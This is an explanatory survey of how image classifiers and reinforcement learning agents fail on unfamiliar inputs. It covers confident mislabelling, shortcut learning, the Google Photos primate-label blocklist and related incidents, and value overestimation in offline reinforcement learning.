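The aeroplane's tail and wing tips are pointed, so from the side the classifier labels it a cat with the same confidence as it would a typical cat. The classifier doesn't measure the engines or metal skin, because doing so would not have helped to classify any training image. From the front, neither feature responds much, so a confidence threshold would catch the error. The classifier fails silently only when the aeroplane happens to show one of the shapes that separated cats from dogs.

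### Dogs with the features of cats and trucks

Li and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They trained a standard image network on only the aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. They then gave it images of dogs. In a plot of the two main directions in which the features varied, the dogs overlapped almost entirely with the cats. A detector that measured how far an image's features lay from those of the known classes had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

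A smaller network trained to tell cars from trucks confidently labelled dogs "truck", with nearly the same confidence it had on real trucks. The images were clearly of dogs, so ambiguous pictures or bad labels could not explain the errors.

A detector may perform poorly because the network's features lack the necessary information or because it uses them badly. To distinguish these causes, Garrepalli proposed an "oracle" detector that receives only the network's features but is trained on labelled examples of both the known and the new classes. A real detector would not have labelled examples of the new classes. If the oracle succeeds, the features contain the information and researchers should look for a better scoring method; otherwise, they need a network with better features. Garrepalli applied this test to several leading methods and concluded that both the features and the scoring needed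 improvement.

Li and colleagues ran a similar test on four larger networks trained on the thousand categories of ImageNet-1K. Their oracle was a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. They trained it to separate ordinary ImageNet images from one of three other collections: objects outside the thousand categories (ImageNet-OOD), textures, and photographs of plants and animals. The oracle still made errors on held-out images, and it could not clearly separate the two groups on the harder collections.

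Li and colleagues call the oracle's shortfall from a perfect AUROC "irreducible", on the grounds that no detector using these features could remove it. This is slightly too strong, because the oracle is a linear classifier, which can only draw a flat boundary, and a more flexible classifier might separate some of the remaining images. But the oracle was trained on examples of the objects it had to detect, an advantage that practical detectors lack.

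Features that do reveal new objects can also be hard to find. When Li and colleagues restricted a distance-based detector to the directions that best exposed a given collection of new objects, its AUROC rose by more than ten points (out of 100) on average. The directions that worked best for one collection made detection worse on others, so an engineer who doesn't know which new objects will appear cannot choose the directions in advance.

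New classes that closely resemble the training classes are especially likely to cause confident errors. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (Lang, 2024) calls this the "familiarity trap". Less similar inputs can also cause confident errors. Li and colleagues found that a network trained on ImageNet was often highly confident about photographs of striped patterns, and that using its confidence to tell these photographs from ordinary test images worked about as well as guessing. A plausible explanation is that stripes alone activate features the network uses to recognise zebras, an ImageNet class.

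### Unfamiliar ages, breeds and species

The same problem can affect a known class that appears in an unfamiliar form. In *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* (2020), Li and Hoiem trained classifiers on part of the variation within each class and tested them on the rest. For example, they trained a gender classifier on faces of people aged 18 to 59 and tested it on younger and older people. Every test image still belonged to one of the classes the classifier had learned, so this was covariate shift.

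For each task, the table gives the share of wrong labels and the calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Task | Left out of training | Wrong labels: familiar | Wrong labels: unfamiliar | Calibration error: familiar | Calibration error: unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female | Ages under 18 and over 59 | 2.8% | 14.7% | 1.3 | 10.9 |
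| Cat or dog | 3 cat and 5 dog breeds | 1.6% | 9.5% | 1.0 | 7.8 |
| Mammal, bird, fish, or reptile/amphibian | Half of the animal categories | 10.4% | 29.1% | 4.8 | 18.7 |

The gender classifier's confidence did not fall enough on unfamiliar images to match its higher error rate. When it was at least 99% confident, it was 12 times as likely to be wrong about a person from an unfamiliar age group as about one from a familiar age group. A system that accepts only predictions above 99% confidence would still accept these errors.

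Li and Hoiem suggest that this happens because training leaves p(y|x) unregulated where p(x) is close to zero. For example, if ear shape separates all the cat and dog breeds in the training data, the network may not learn any other feature that would distinguish a new breed of dog with pointed ears from a cat.

Calibration error rose less when the shift was smaller. In a fourth test, the familiar and unfamiliar images came from two collections of everyday objects, both gathered from Flickr in similar ways, and the error rose only from 0.5 to 1.0 points.

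Corrections fitted to familiar images helped less on unfamiliar ones. Temperature scaling cut the gender classifier's calibration error by 73% on familiar ages but by only 20% on unfamiliar ones. Averaging the predictions of ten temperature-scaled networks worked best overall. Across the three tasks in the table, it cut calibration error on unfamiliar images by 29% to 57%, but wrong labels by at most 8%. Li and Hoiem recommend collecting a small validation set from a different source, because one drawn from the training distribution makes the confidence on unfamiliar images look more reliable than it is.

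### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

A feature can separate the training classes even if it is unrelated to what the labels mean. Relying on such features is called shortcut learning. The model can score well on a test set from the same source as the training data, because the features predict the label there too, but they don't predict it in data from elsewhere.

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from one and 1.2% of those from the other, so an X-ray's source was a strong clue to the diagnosis. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861, which is the chance that a random patient with pneumonia ranks above a random patient without it. Networks could also identify the hospital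 system from the image in more than 99.9% of cases.

The pneumonia network had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospital systems and 0.815 on X-rays from a third. The drop was statistically significant, although the set from the third system was small and the estimate is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885).

A network can score lower at a new hospital for many reasons. To test whether differing pneumonia rates were one of them, Zech and colleagues selected training images so that pneumonia was either equally common in the two hospital systems or ten times as common in one. With equal rates, the network did about as well at the third hospital as on its own test images. With the tenfold difference, it scored higher on its own test images but not at the third hospital, so an ordinary test set would have made the unbalanced training data look better. This is good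 evidence that the network had been using the hospital an image came from to predict pneumonia.

The X-rays from the third hospital showed the same kind of anatomy and the same disease as the training images, so a check for strange-looking objects would have found little.

### Missing features and new features

New objects often get lower confidence than known ones, so their representations cannot overlap completely with those of known classes. Dietterich and Guyer propose an explanation they call the familiarity hypothesis, which is that methods based on a classifier's logits detect new objects mainly by the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones.

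Many of a network's features are positive when a certain pattern is in the image and zero otherwise, so a class's logit is high when many of the patterns associated with the class are present. A new object usually has fewer of these patterns, which lowers even its largest logit. Dietterich and Guyer counted the features with values above 1 in a network trained on six of the CIFAR-10 classes. Images of those classes had about ten such features on average, compared with six for images of the other four classes. Kang and colleagues similarly found that strange inputs produce shorter feature vectors.

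Dietterich and Guyer tested whether the missing features belonged to the object or the background. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including dogs, boats and trains, then identified the features that respond to the object by blurring it in each image and recording which features changed. On 857 images of seven new kinds of object, the features that normally respond to a known object and raise its logit accounted for virtually all of the variation in the novelty score. In the image with the highest novelty score, weaker responses from these features lowered the largest logit by 6.2, while the other three types of feature together lowered it by about 1.3.

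In the new images that scored as least novel, the familiar features, which the network uses to recognise the known class, responded more strongly than they did on average for that class. Because of this overlap, the images' logits did not indicate that the object was new.

If a detector flags objects as new when familiar features are absent, hiding a known object should make it look new. Blurring confirmed this. The largest logit separated known from new objects with an AUROC of 0.671 when both were clear, and 0.540 when the known objects were blurred. Blurring causes false alarms, but Dietterich and Guyer also predict that a detector will silently miss a new object when the image also contains a known one, because the known object activates its usual features and keeps the largest logit high. They suggest finding the separate objects first and scoring each one.

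*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) adds the attenuation hypothesis, which holds that the last layer can discard evidence of novelty that the features still contain. A feature that matters for one class is often useless for another, so training gives it a weight near zero in the second class's logit. This helps the network tell known classes apart, but it also suppresses features that a new object activates unexpectedly.

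Suppose the network in the made-up aeroplane example has a third feature, M, which measures metallic shine and has a weight of 0.05 in both logits. M is 0.2 for a typical cat and 5 for the aeroplane. It adds 0.25 to each of the aeroplane's logits, so the gap between them does not change and the network is still 98% confident that the aeroplane is a cat. Comparing the aeroplane's raw features with those of an average cat would reveal the difference.

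Rabinowitz and colleagues illustrate a similar effect with a single ImageNet class. They compared images of the class with the images of unknown objects that the network had most confidently assigned to it. The average logit was 8.959 for the known images and 8.143 for the unknown ones, so the two groups are hard to tell apart by logit. A score that also used the features before weighting averaged 0.647 for the known images and 0.369 for the unknown ones. The method can only recover information that the network has computed, so it would not help if the features of dogs and cats were identical.

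*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2023) describes a detector that treats rockets as normal and has to flag everything else. It misses aeroplanes because their features lie close to those of rockets. When features are this similar, the evidence of novelty has to come from the image itself. Sivaprasad and Fritz used a type of network whose computation on a given image can be written as a single set of weights, one for each input number. The researchers treat poor alignment between these weights and the image as a sign of novelty, because it means that much of the image did not contribute to the result. Adding a measure of this alignment to a familiarity score reduced missed anomalies by up to 40% on difficult benchmarks.

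### How much scale helps

If networks learn only the distinctions their training requires, training them to make more distinctions should help them detect new objects. Dietterich and Guyer tested this on CIFAR-100, with ten known classes and ten new ones. They trained one network on the known classes alone and another on those plus the 80 remaining classes. When they scored both networks using only the logits of the ten known classes, the AUROC was 0.757 for the first and 0.886 for the second. The extra classes led the second network to learn more specialised features. New objects still activated fewer features than known ones, so the second network still relied on the absence of familiar features to detect them.

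Larger models trained on more data also improve gradually. Li and colleagues compared twelve image models, the largest being ViT-G/14 DINOv2, which was pre-trained on internet-scale image data. The table shows the share of ImageNet-OOD images that passed as normal for three of the models, using two scores. A lower share is better.

| Model | FPR95 using confidence | FPR95 using the largest logit |
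|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83% | 85% |
| ResNet-50 | 77% | 80% |
| ViT-G/14 DINOv2 | 56% | 45% |

Even for the largest model, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect. This means that, given a random new image and a random ordinary one, the oracle would rank them in the wrong order more than one time in twenty. The best practical detectors did worse. Li and colleagues conclude that models learn the missing distinctions extremely slowly as they grow.

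Some of the progress may come from pre-training on more categories, which leaves fewer objects new to the network. In a comparison of 54 models, Li and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers were generally better at detecting unfamiliar images. Among the most accurate, however, the pre-training data mattered more. Models pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet did much better on ImageNet-OOD, with almost no difference in ordinary accuracy, and that larger version contains the categories from which ImageNet-OOD was drawn. This helps anyone who expects to encounter those categories, but it is weak evidence of how well the models detect objects that were also missing from pre-training.

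Vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words, have no fixed list of labels. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *OODBench* that this makes it hard to say which categories are new to these models. They instead tested common categories in unfamiliar circumstances, such as when an object has little to do with the main scene or appears in an unusual form. From collections of everyday and street scenes, they selected objects that two older image-text models, CLIP and BLIP-2, matched poorly to the correct name. They put objects that only one model matched poorly in an easier set and objects that both matched poorly in a harder one.

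The ten models tested had to determine whether an image contained a given object. Each question also appeared in a negative form, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 50%.

| Model | Ordinary cases | Easier unfamiliar cases | Harder unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |

Asking the models to reason step by step raised Gemini's accuracy on the harder cases to 73.5% but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary cases to 78.1%.

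These are large drops for everyday objects, and they show that removing the fixed list of labels does not by itself make a model reliable. A yes-or-no question also restricts the model to a closed set of two answers. But the benchmark exaggerates how often such failures would occur in normal use, because Lin and colleagues selected cases that were already difficult for similar models. They also scored the answers only as right or wrong, so the results do not show whether the models were less confident when they were wrong. GPT-4o and the other models tested are older than the leading models of late 2026, which could be considerably more accurate on these images.

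## Offensive photo labels and their removal

The best-known labelling error in a consumer product came from Google Photos, an app that sorts a user's pictures into folders by what they show. In June 2015, a month after the app's release, the software engineer Jacky Alciné found a folder named "gorillas". According to Metz (2021), in *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?*, it held more than 80 pictures that Alciné had taken of a friend at a concert. The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas* (2023) describes the photos as showing both Alciné and the friend. Both are Black, and the label repeated a centuries-old racist insult.

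The failure was silent because nothing in the app marked the label as doubtful. Google responded only after Alciné posted a screenshot on Twitter. Two former employees told the New York Times that the company had not asked enough staff to try the feature before release.

The 80 photos showed the same event, so whatever misled the classifier on one of them probably misled it on the rest. A tester who sampled single photos from many users could measure a tiny error rate without learning that a few users would get a whole folder of mislabeled photos.

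### Google's reply

Yonatan Zunger, Google's chief architect for social products, apologised to Alciné on Twitter, and the company soon removed the "gorilla" label. Rappler (2015) reports that Zunger also promised longer-term fixes, including better recognition of dark-skinned faces and a list of words "to be careful about in photos of people".

Android Authority's *Google apologizes for tagging black people as gorillas in Photos app* (2015) reports that Zunger said Google's software had earlier labelled people of all races as dogs. The photo-sharing site Flickr had introduced its own tagging software shortly before, and it tagged a Black man and a white woman as apes, according to a news report kept in the AI Incident Database. The same kind of error hurts some people far more than others, and a classifier has no information about that unless its developers supply it.

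### The tests of 2018 and 2023

Reporters loaded 40,000 images, many of them of animals, into Google Photos for WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018). The app found pandas and poodles but returned "no results" for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey". It did find baboons, gibbons, marmosets and orangutans, as well as capuchin and colobus monkeys if the search left out the word "monkey". A Google spokesperson confirmed that the company had blocked "gorilla" in searches and image tags after the 2015 incident, and that it now blocked the other three words too.

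This is a label blocklist, a hand-written list of labels that the software must not show, whatever score the classifier gives them. The photos stay in the collection, and other search terms can still find some of them. When WIRED uploaded 20 pictures of chimpanzees and gorillas, searches for "forest", "jungle" or "zoo" returned some of them.

The New York Times used only 44 images but compared four companies. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but failed to find gorillas, chimpanzees, monkeys, baboons and orangutans. Apple Photos also found most animals but few primates. Its only results for "gorilla" were pictures containing the printed word, such as one of a roll of Gorilla Tape. Both apps found lemurs, which are primates but look much less like people. Amazon's app returned various primates for "gorilla", and Microsoft's found no animals.

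Searches for baboons and orangutans had worked in Google Photos in 2018, so the blocklist had apparently grown. With so few test images, poor recognition could also explain a failed search. But a Google spokesman told the newspaper that the company prevented the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

Google Lens, which identifies what a phone's camera is pointed at, did not name a gorilla but offered similar pictures from the web, which showed gorillas. This is further evidence that the software could match the animal and that only its output was limited.

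Apple declined to comment, so the evidence that it uses a blocklist is indirect. The gap dates back to at least 2019. The blog post *suggested searches in apple photos* (2019) reports that a search for "gorilla" returned nothing in a collection that contained gorillas. In *Can't find monkeys in photos on my device* (2019), a post on Apple's support forum, an iPhone user says that searching for "monkey" found nothing, while "animals" brought up the monkeys. A classifier that had never learned to recognise monkeys could give the same results, though that would be odd in an app that recognises so many other animals.

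### The same products in 2025 and 2026

Both companies have since rebuilt their search. Apple Photos has accepted searches in ordinary language since iOS 18, according to MacRumors. Google added Ask Photos, which uses its Gemini models to answer questions about a user's pictures. Google's *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance* still calls the feature experimental.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 2023 test on the new versions, so it is uncertain whether the primate block is still in place. Shah (2026), in *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature*, reports complaints that Ask Photos often struggles to find a monkey at the zoo. A block would explain this, but so would poor search, since users also complained that Ask Photos could no longer find text in images. Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS* states that the block was still in place nearly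 a decade later, but describes no test.

Google Photos appears to block other words too. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) describes a user whose searches for "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" and "joints" failed in both Ask Photos and the older search, while "hemp" brought up the expected pictures. This is one user's report, and Google had not yet commented. If the report is right, the block misses related words that are not on its list, as WIRED found with capuchins.

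### Facebook's "primates" prompt

In June 2020 the Daily Mail, a British newspaper, posted a video on Facebook of an encounter between a white man and a group of Black men. An automated prompt asked viewers whether they wanted to see more "videos about primates". WNYC's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'* (2021) notes that the video had been online for more than a year when the error became news in September 2021. Facebook called it a "clearly unacceptable error", according to Inquirer Technology's *Facebook mistakenly labels black men 'primates'* (2021), and switched off the whole topic recommendation feature while it looked for the cause.

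Switching off the feature was a broader response than Google's because it removed every recommended topic, including the harmless ones, but it meant nobody had to guess which other words might cause offense.

"Primates" is also a biologically correct description of any group of people, so a test that checked the label against a dictionary would have counted it as right. Kayser-Bril makes the same point in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* about "Mammal", which a Google service attached to drawings of people with dark skin. The label is an insult because software applies it to some people but not others.

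### Too few photos, or the wrong labels on them

The former Google employees blamed the training data, which they said contained too few photos of Black people. Their account is the best available evidence on the 2015 error because they had worked on the technology, but the New York Times did not name them and Google has not released the data.

Tests of other companies' services make the explanation plausible. Metz describes a study in which the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini tested commercial services that identify a person's sex from a photo. The services were wrong about 1% of the time for lighter-skinned men. For women with dark skin, Microsoft's service was wrong about 21% of the time and IBM's about 35%. The task had no animal labels, so such labels could not have caused these mistakes.

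But a classifier can harm even a group that is well represented in its training data, if the group's pictures appear mostly under one label. Metz gives the example of Clarifai, an American company that trained a filter to separate pornography from harmless pictures. The harmless pictures came from stock photo services and showed mostly white people, whereas the people in the pornography were more racially diverse. Deborah Raji, who worked there, noticed that the system was learning to classify pictures of Black people as pornography. Like the pneumonia network that had learned to recognise hospitals, it used a feature that happened to separate the training classes.

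Insulting labels can also be in the training data. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) reports dehumanising depictions of Black people in LAION, a public collection of images and captions from the web, and shows examples labelled "gorilla". A network trained on such pairs would learn the insult as a correct answer. Gathering more data from the same source would not help. Nobody has shown that Google's 2015 data contained anything similar.

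### People and animals on one list

A second explanation is that the software had to choose among labels for people and labels for animals. Developers can test this directly with CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI released in 2021, because it picks the best match for a picture from any list of labels they supply. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, describes a test on photographs of faces using 14 labels that combined race and gender, three related to crime, and four for non-humans: "animal", "chimpanzee", "gorilla" and "orangutan".

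*Evaluating CLIP* (2021) reports that CLIP put 4.9% of the faces into a non-human class. The share was 14.4% for images of Black people and at most 7.6% for any other racial group. It was also high for people under 20, at about 14%. After the researchers added one label, "child", CLIP put far fewer young people in the non-human or crime-related classes.

A made-up example shows how one extra label can change the output. Suppose a photo of a girl gets a logit of 2.0 for "woman" and 2.3 for "animal", and all other labels are negligible. Softmax gives "animal" 57%, making it the top label. If "child" is added with a logit of 4.0, it gets 76% and "animal" falls to 14%, although the rest of the network and the other logits have not changed.

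So the list of labels can cause some of these errors and prevent others. The list does not explain why the rate was so much higher for Black people, who had race and gender labels as the other groups did. The researchers chose the labels to provoke harmful errors, so 4.9% is a poor estimate of how often a photo app would make them.

### Whether the photos were out-of-distribution

"Out-of-distribution" fits the Google case only under some assumptions about the training data. The table sets out three possibilities.

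| Training data in 2015 | How Alciné's photos would count | Most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Few dark-skinned people, correctly labelled | Covariate shift | More photos of dark-skinned people |
| No label that fits a person | Semantic shift | A label for people |
| Photos of Black people with insulting labels | In-distribution | Correcting the labels |

The former employees' account supports the first row. Google had collected images to teach the software to identify people as well as animals and objects, which counts against the second row. No public information rules out the third row.

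Even in the first row, the shift is mild. The training data and the users' photos do differ in distribution when a group is rare in the first and common in the second. But a photo of a person at a concert is ordinary, and a detector built to flag strange inputs might well have passed it. The term "shift" can also mislead, because it describes a gap in the company's training data, not anything unusual about the people in the pictures.

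Outsiders do not know how many dark-skinned people the training images showed, what the full list of labels was, what score a label needed before the app displayed it, or what score the classifier gave to "gorilla" on Alciné's photos. That last score may have been fairly low, in which case a higher threshold would have prevented the error.

Outsiders can test an image-labelling service by changing one thing in a picture and seeing whether the label changes. Kayser-Bril and colleagues at AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group in Berlin, did this with cartoon characters. In most cases, darkening a character's skin was enough for Google's service to label it an animal. Apple's software labelled two versions of a drawing "People" but added "Animals" only to the one with darker skin. These results are good evidence that skin tone affected the labels, at least in drawings, but they don't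 show why. Kayser-Bril concludes that nobody can identify the precise causes without an independent audit.

### When a label is worth showing

The third explanation is that software can treat every mistake as equally bad. An app does this if it always shows its highest-scoring label. Ordinary training does it too, because the penalty depends on the probability given to the correct class, not on which wrong class got the rest. Calling a chimpanzee a gorilla counts the same as calling a person a gorilla.

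Suppose instead that a correct label is worth 1, an insulting error costs 1,000, and showing no label is worth 0. If the label is correct with probability p, the expected value of showing it is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1,000

This is positive only when p is above 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. In general, if a correct label has benefit b and an error does harm c, the threshold is c/(b + c), which is 0.5 when b and c are equal.

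In 2020, AlgorithmWatch found that Google's photo-labelling service labelled a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer "gun", but labelled the same hand "tool" after someone lightened the skin in the photo. Google apologised, and according to Kayser-Bril it now shows the label "gun" only when the software is highly certain.

A single threshold is cruder than necessary because the penalty for a wrong label depends on what the picture shows. Mistaking a chimpanzee for a gorilla might carry a penalty of only 1. The next table applies each penalty separately, using made-up probabilities.

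| Photo | Gorilla | Chimpanzee | Person | Expected value of showing "gorilla" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ape in poor light | 0.90 | 0.0999 | 0.0001 | +0.70 |
| Distant figure | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 | −9.01 |
| Person, confidently misread | 0.9995 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | +0.90 |

The first photo's score is well below 0.999, but the only doubt is which ape it shows, so the label is worth the risk. The second photo's score is higher, but its label is not worth the risk. For the third, the calculation leads to an insulting label because its probabilities are wrong.

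An overconfident network's wrong labels can therefore pass any confidence threshold below 1, whether the overconfidence comes from extrapolation or overlapping features. A threshold chosen on familiar faces may also let through far more errors on unfamiliar ones, as with Li and Hoiem's gender classifier.

The bar is harder to meet at scale. Suppose users upload a million photos of gorillas and a billion photos of people. If the app correctly labels 900,000 of the gorillas but labels one person in a million a gorilla, it produces 1,000 insults. With each insult weighted as heavily as 1,000 correct labels, the total is 900,000 − 1,000 × 1,000, or −100,000. The label does more harm than good, even with a lower error rate than almost any other product has.

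Such a rate is also hard to check. To be 95% sure that errors occur less than once in a million photos, a tester needs about three million photos with no errors. Those photos would have to show the people most at risk, since an average over all users could hide a much higher rate for one group.

Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and advised the Photos team after the incident, made a similar argument to the New York Times. She said one has to weigh how often anybody needs to label a gorilla against the harm of repeating the stereotype. She added that with billions of users, even a very rare error will happen to someone.

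### What removing a label achieves

Removing a label is equivalent to setting its threshold above 1. No score can reach that threshold, so the method works even when the network is completely confident in a wrong label. None of the corrections to confidence described earlier can guarantee this. Removing the label also took Google very little time, whereas collecting new photos and retraining would have taken much longer.

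When engineers block a label, users can't search for some of their own pictures. This matters little to most people, but more to a zookeeper or a wildlife photographer. The problem also grows as more labels are blocked. If engineers block only "gorilla", the classifier may label the same photo "chimpanzee", which is just as insulting, so they have to block similar labels too.

General labels escape the list, as the "Animal" and "Mammal" cases show. An app could hardly block those without giving up on animals altogether.

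Zunger's list of words to be careful about in photos of people suggests a narrower rule, under which the app would hide "gorilla" only when it also detects a person. Photos of gorillas alone would stay searchable. But the rule works only if the software detects the person in the photos that the classifier has misread, and detectors have also had trouble with people with dark skin. Buolamwini found that one failed to track her face until she put on a white mask, and critics reported that HP's face-tracking webcams could not detect some dark-skinned people.

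Removing a label doesn't change the network's features, so the same mistake can recur when engineers use a similar network for another purpose. Years after the Photos incident, Google's Nest home-security camera mistook some Black people for animals, according to a person who worked at Google at the time. Internal testing, which the former employees said was inadequate in 2015, caught the error, and Google fixed it before customers had the feature.

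Blocking a label also hides whether the classifier has improved. Google says it has made its image collections more diverse, and Vicente Ordóñez, a computer vision researcher at Rice University, speculated in 2023 that both Google and Apple could by then tell primates from people. Users would get no results for "gorilla" whether he was right or the classifier had not changed since 2015.

Removing the label at once was the right decision, since the harm was serious and the loss small. Mitchell supported it "at least for a while". Whether it was still right eight years later depends on how often the current classifier would apply the label to a photo of a person, and only Google can measure that.

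### The ImageNet person categories

ImageNet's maintainers removed labels for a different reason. The full collection took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words, and so inherited slurs and judgements of character. In 2019 Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen drew attention to these with ImageNet Roulette, a website that labelled visitors' photos using a classifier trained on ImageNet's categories for people. Some visitors received racist or other insulting labels.

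In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2020) reviewed 2,832 person categories and judged 1,593 of them potentially offensive. They found that annotators could reliably picture only 158 of the other 1,239, and that the rest described things a photograph does not show.

Removing these labels is easy to justify under the decision rule. No photograph is good evidence that somebody is a hypocrite or a kleptomaniac, so showing the label has almost no benefit. Removing "gorilla", however, takes away a label that is correct and useful for photographs of gorillas.

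A network trained on the cleaned collection never learns the offensive categories, whereas Google's blocklist hides an answer that the network may still compute. Networks trained before the change, and old copies of the data, keep the labels. Yang and colleagues also proposed a tool to balance the images within a category by skin colour, gender and age. This addresses the shortage of examples, which removing words does not.

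Removing labels for people can cause new errors if nothing replaces them. ImageNet-1K, the thousand-category version, has classes for gorillas, chimpanzees and orangutans but only three for people: baseball players, scuba divers and bridegrooms. A classifier limited to that list has no correct label for an ordinary portrait, so it has to assign the label of an object in the picture or an animal. The CLIP experiment with "child" suggests that adding a suitable label for people would prevent some of the worst errors.

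## How reinforcement learning agents act on misread observations

A reinforcement learning agent that misreads its surroundings acts on the misreading, and the action changes what it observes next. A wrong photo label, by contrast, does harm when somebody sees it. Amodei and colleagues consider systems that control things directly riskier than those that only make recommendations, because people may not be able to correct or oversee the harm.

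### From observation to action

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) tests reinforcement learning agents for safety problems in small grid worlds. At each step, the agent receives the grid as a table of numbers, with a different number for each kind of cell, such as wall, lava or goal. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units each turns the table into features, and its last layer turns the features into a score for each action (up, down, left and right). The agent selects an action, the world changes, and the agent receives the next table.

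The meaning of the scores depends on the training method, which differs between the two agents tested, Rainbow and A2C. Rainbow's scores are value estimates, and it takes the action with the highest one, apart from occasional random moves. A2C uses softmax to turn its scores into probabilities and draws its action from them.

Neither design lets the agent decline to act, since four scores always yield an action. Engineers can add a fifth action, such as stopping to call a person, but the network must learn its score from the same training. If calling loses 5 points and the agent nearly always reaches the goal in training, it learns to give calling a low score. On an unfamiliar grid, its score for calling is as unfounded as its other scores. A network would be an exception if it fell back on averages for unfamiliar inputs, as the classifiers of Kang and colleagues did, and calling had the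 best average result in its task.

An agent can also choose an action that suits what it observes but not the actual state of the world. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates changes in what the agent observes from changes in where it starts, how the world responds and what earns a reward. In its example of an observation change, the agent's view of the grid is shifted by one cell in each direction while the world stays the same. The agent then steers around the places where obstacles appear to be instead of where they are.

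### What the action probabilities measure

Training an A2C agent to maximize reward can push an action's probability towards 1 even when the choice hardly matters. If "up" always earns slightly more than "left", the agent earns the most by choosing "up" every time. Suppose it gives "up" a logit of 5 and the other three actions 0. Softmax then gives "up" a probability of 98%, but this doesn't mean that "up" is 98% likely to be right. A classifier's probabilities do have roughly that meaning on familiar inputs, because it learns from correct answers.

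Engineers also influence how peaked the action probabilities are. A2C's training includes a term that favours varied actions, so that the agent keeps exploring. For several of the grid worlds, including one with lava, the developers reduced the weight of this term to 0 or 0.01 over 500,000 steps. They found that this made the policies less random and earned them more reward. The policies can also be less random on grids the agent has not seen.

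Evenly spread probabilities are not a reliable warning either. In another of the grid worlds, the agent picks one of two boxes, and an opponent puts the reward in the box it expects the agent to avoid. The best policy is to choose at random, so a well-trained agent gives each box a probability of 50%, even though it has met the situation many times.

### Why the highest value estimate is often inflated

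An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick one it has overestimated. If four actions are all worth 0 and the errors in their estimates are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the four averages 1.03. The agent therefore overestimates the value of its chosen action by about 1.03 on average. With ten actions, the figure is 1.54.

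In Q-learning, the family of methods to which Rainbow belongs, these errors also enter the training. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the agent moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards

r + γ · (the largest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

where γ is a discount slightly below 1. An inflated estimate at s′ therefore inflates the estimate at s. If every reward in the four-action example is 0, γ is 0.99 and fresh errors of the same size arise at each state, the estimates one step back are too high by 1.02 on average. Two steps back they are too high by 2.03, and over a long chain of steps the excess levels off at about 102.

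An agent that is still learning from its own actions can correct an overestimate by trying the action, getting a worse result than predicted and lowering the estimate. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) studies agents that cannot do this because they learn from a fixed set of recorded experience. The formula then uses values for actions that nobody tried in state s′, and the network outputs estimates for them even though it has no data on them. The paper calls the resulting mistake extrapolation error.

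Their main experiments used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and DDPG, a method that trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate their value. They gave a new agent one of three sets of experience:

- a million steps from an agent that had acted with a lot of random variation while learning
- the experience of an agent that was learning at the same time, so that both learned from identical data
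- a million steps from a trained expert

In all three cases, the new agent performed far worse than the agent that had collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged from the true values. The second case is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and data, but only the agent that had chosen the actions could test its own overestimates. With the expert's data, the new agent soon learned to prefer actions the expert had not taken, because the data did not include their outcomes.

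Similarly, a deployed agent whose weights no longer change can take an action whose value it overestimates, get a bad result and take the same action the next time. Anyone checking its value estimates before each attempt would see a good outcome predicted.

Fujimoto and colleagues addressed this by having the agent consider only actions like those in the data. One network learns which actions the data contains for similar states and proposes a few, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimated value. They proved that, in environments with finitely many states and no randomness, a simple version of this method does at least as well as the policy that collected the data, starting from any state in the data. The guarantee does not cover other states, so it helps more with unfamiliar actions than with unfamiliar observations.

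### Penalties for unfamiliar actions

Later methods mostly keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour or lower the value estimates of actions outside it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Penalization* that a uniform penalty also suppresses unfamiliar actions that would have been better than any in the data. Their method, DOSER, tries to separate good unfamiliar actions from bad ones.

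One method adds random noise to an action, then uses a network trained on the recorded actions to restore the original. The network restores familiar actions well and unfamiliar ones poorly, so a large error marks an action as unfamiliar. For each marked action, a second network predicts the state that would follow. If that state is also unfamiliar, or looks worse than the state after the best familiar action, training pulls the action's value towards the lowest total reward possible in the task. Otherwise, the action gets a bonus.

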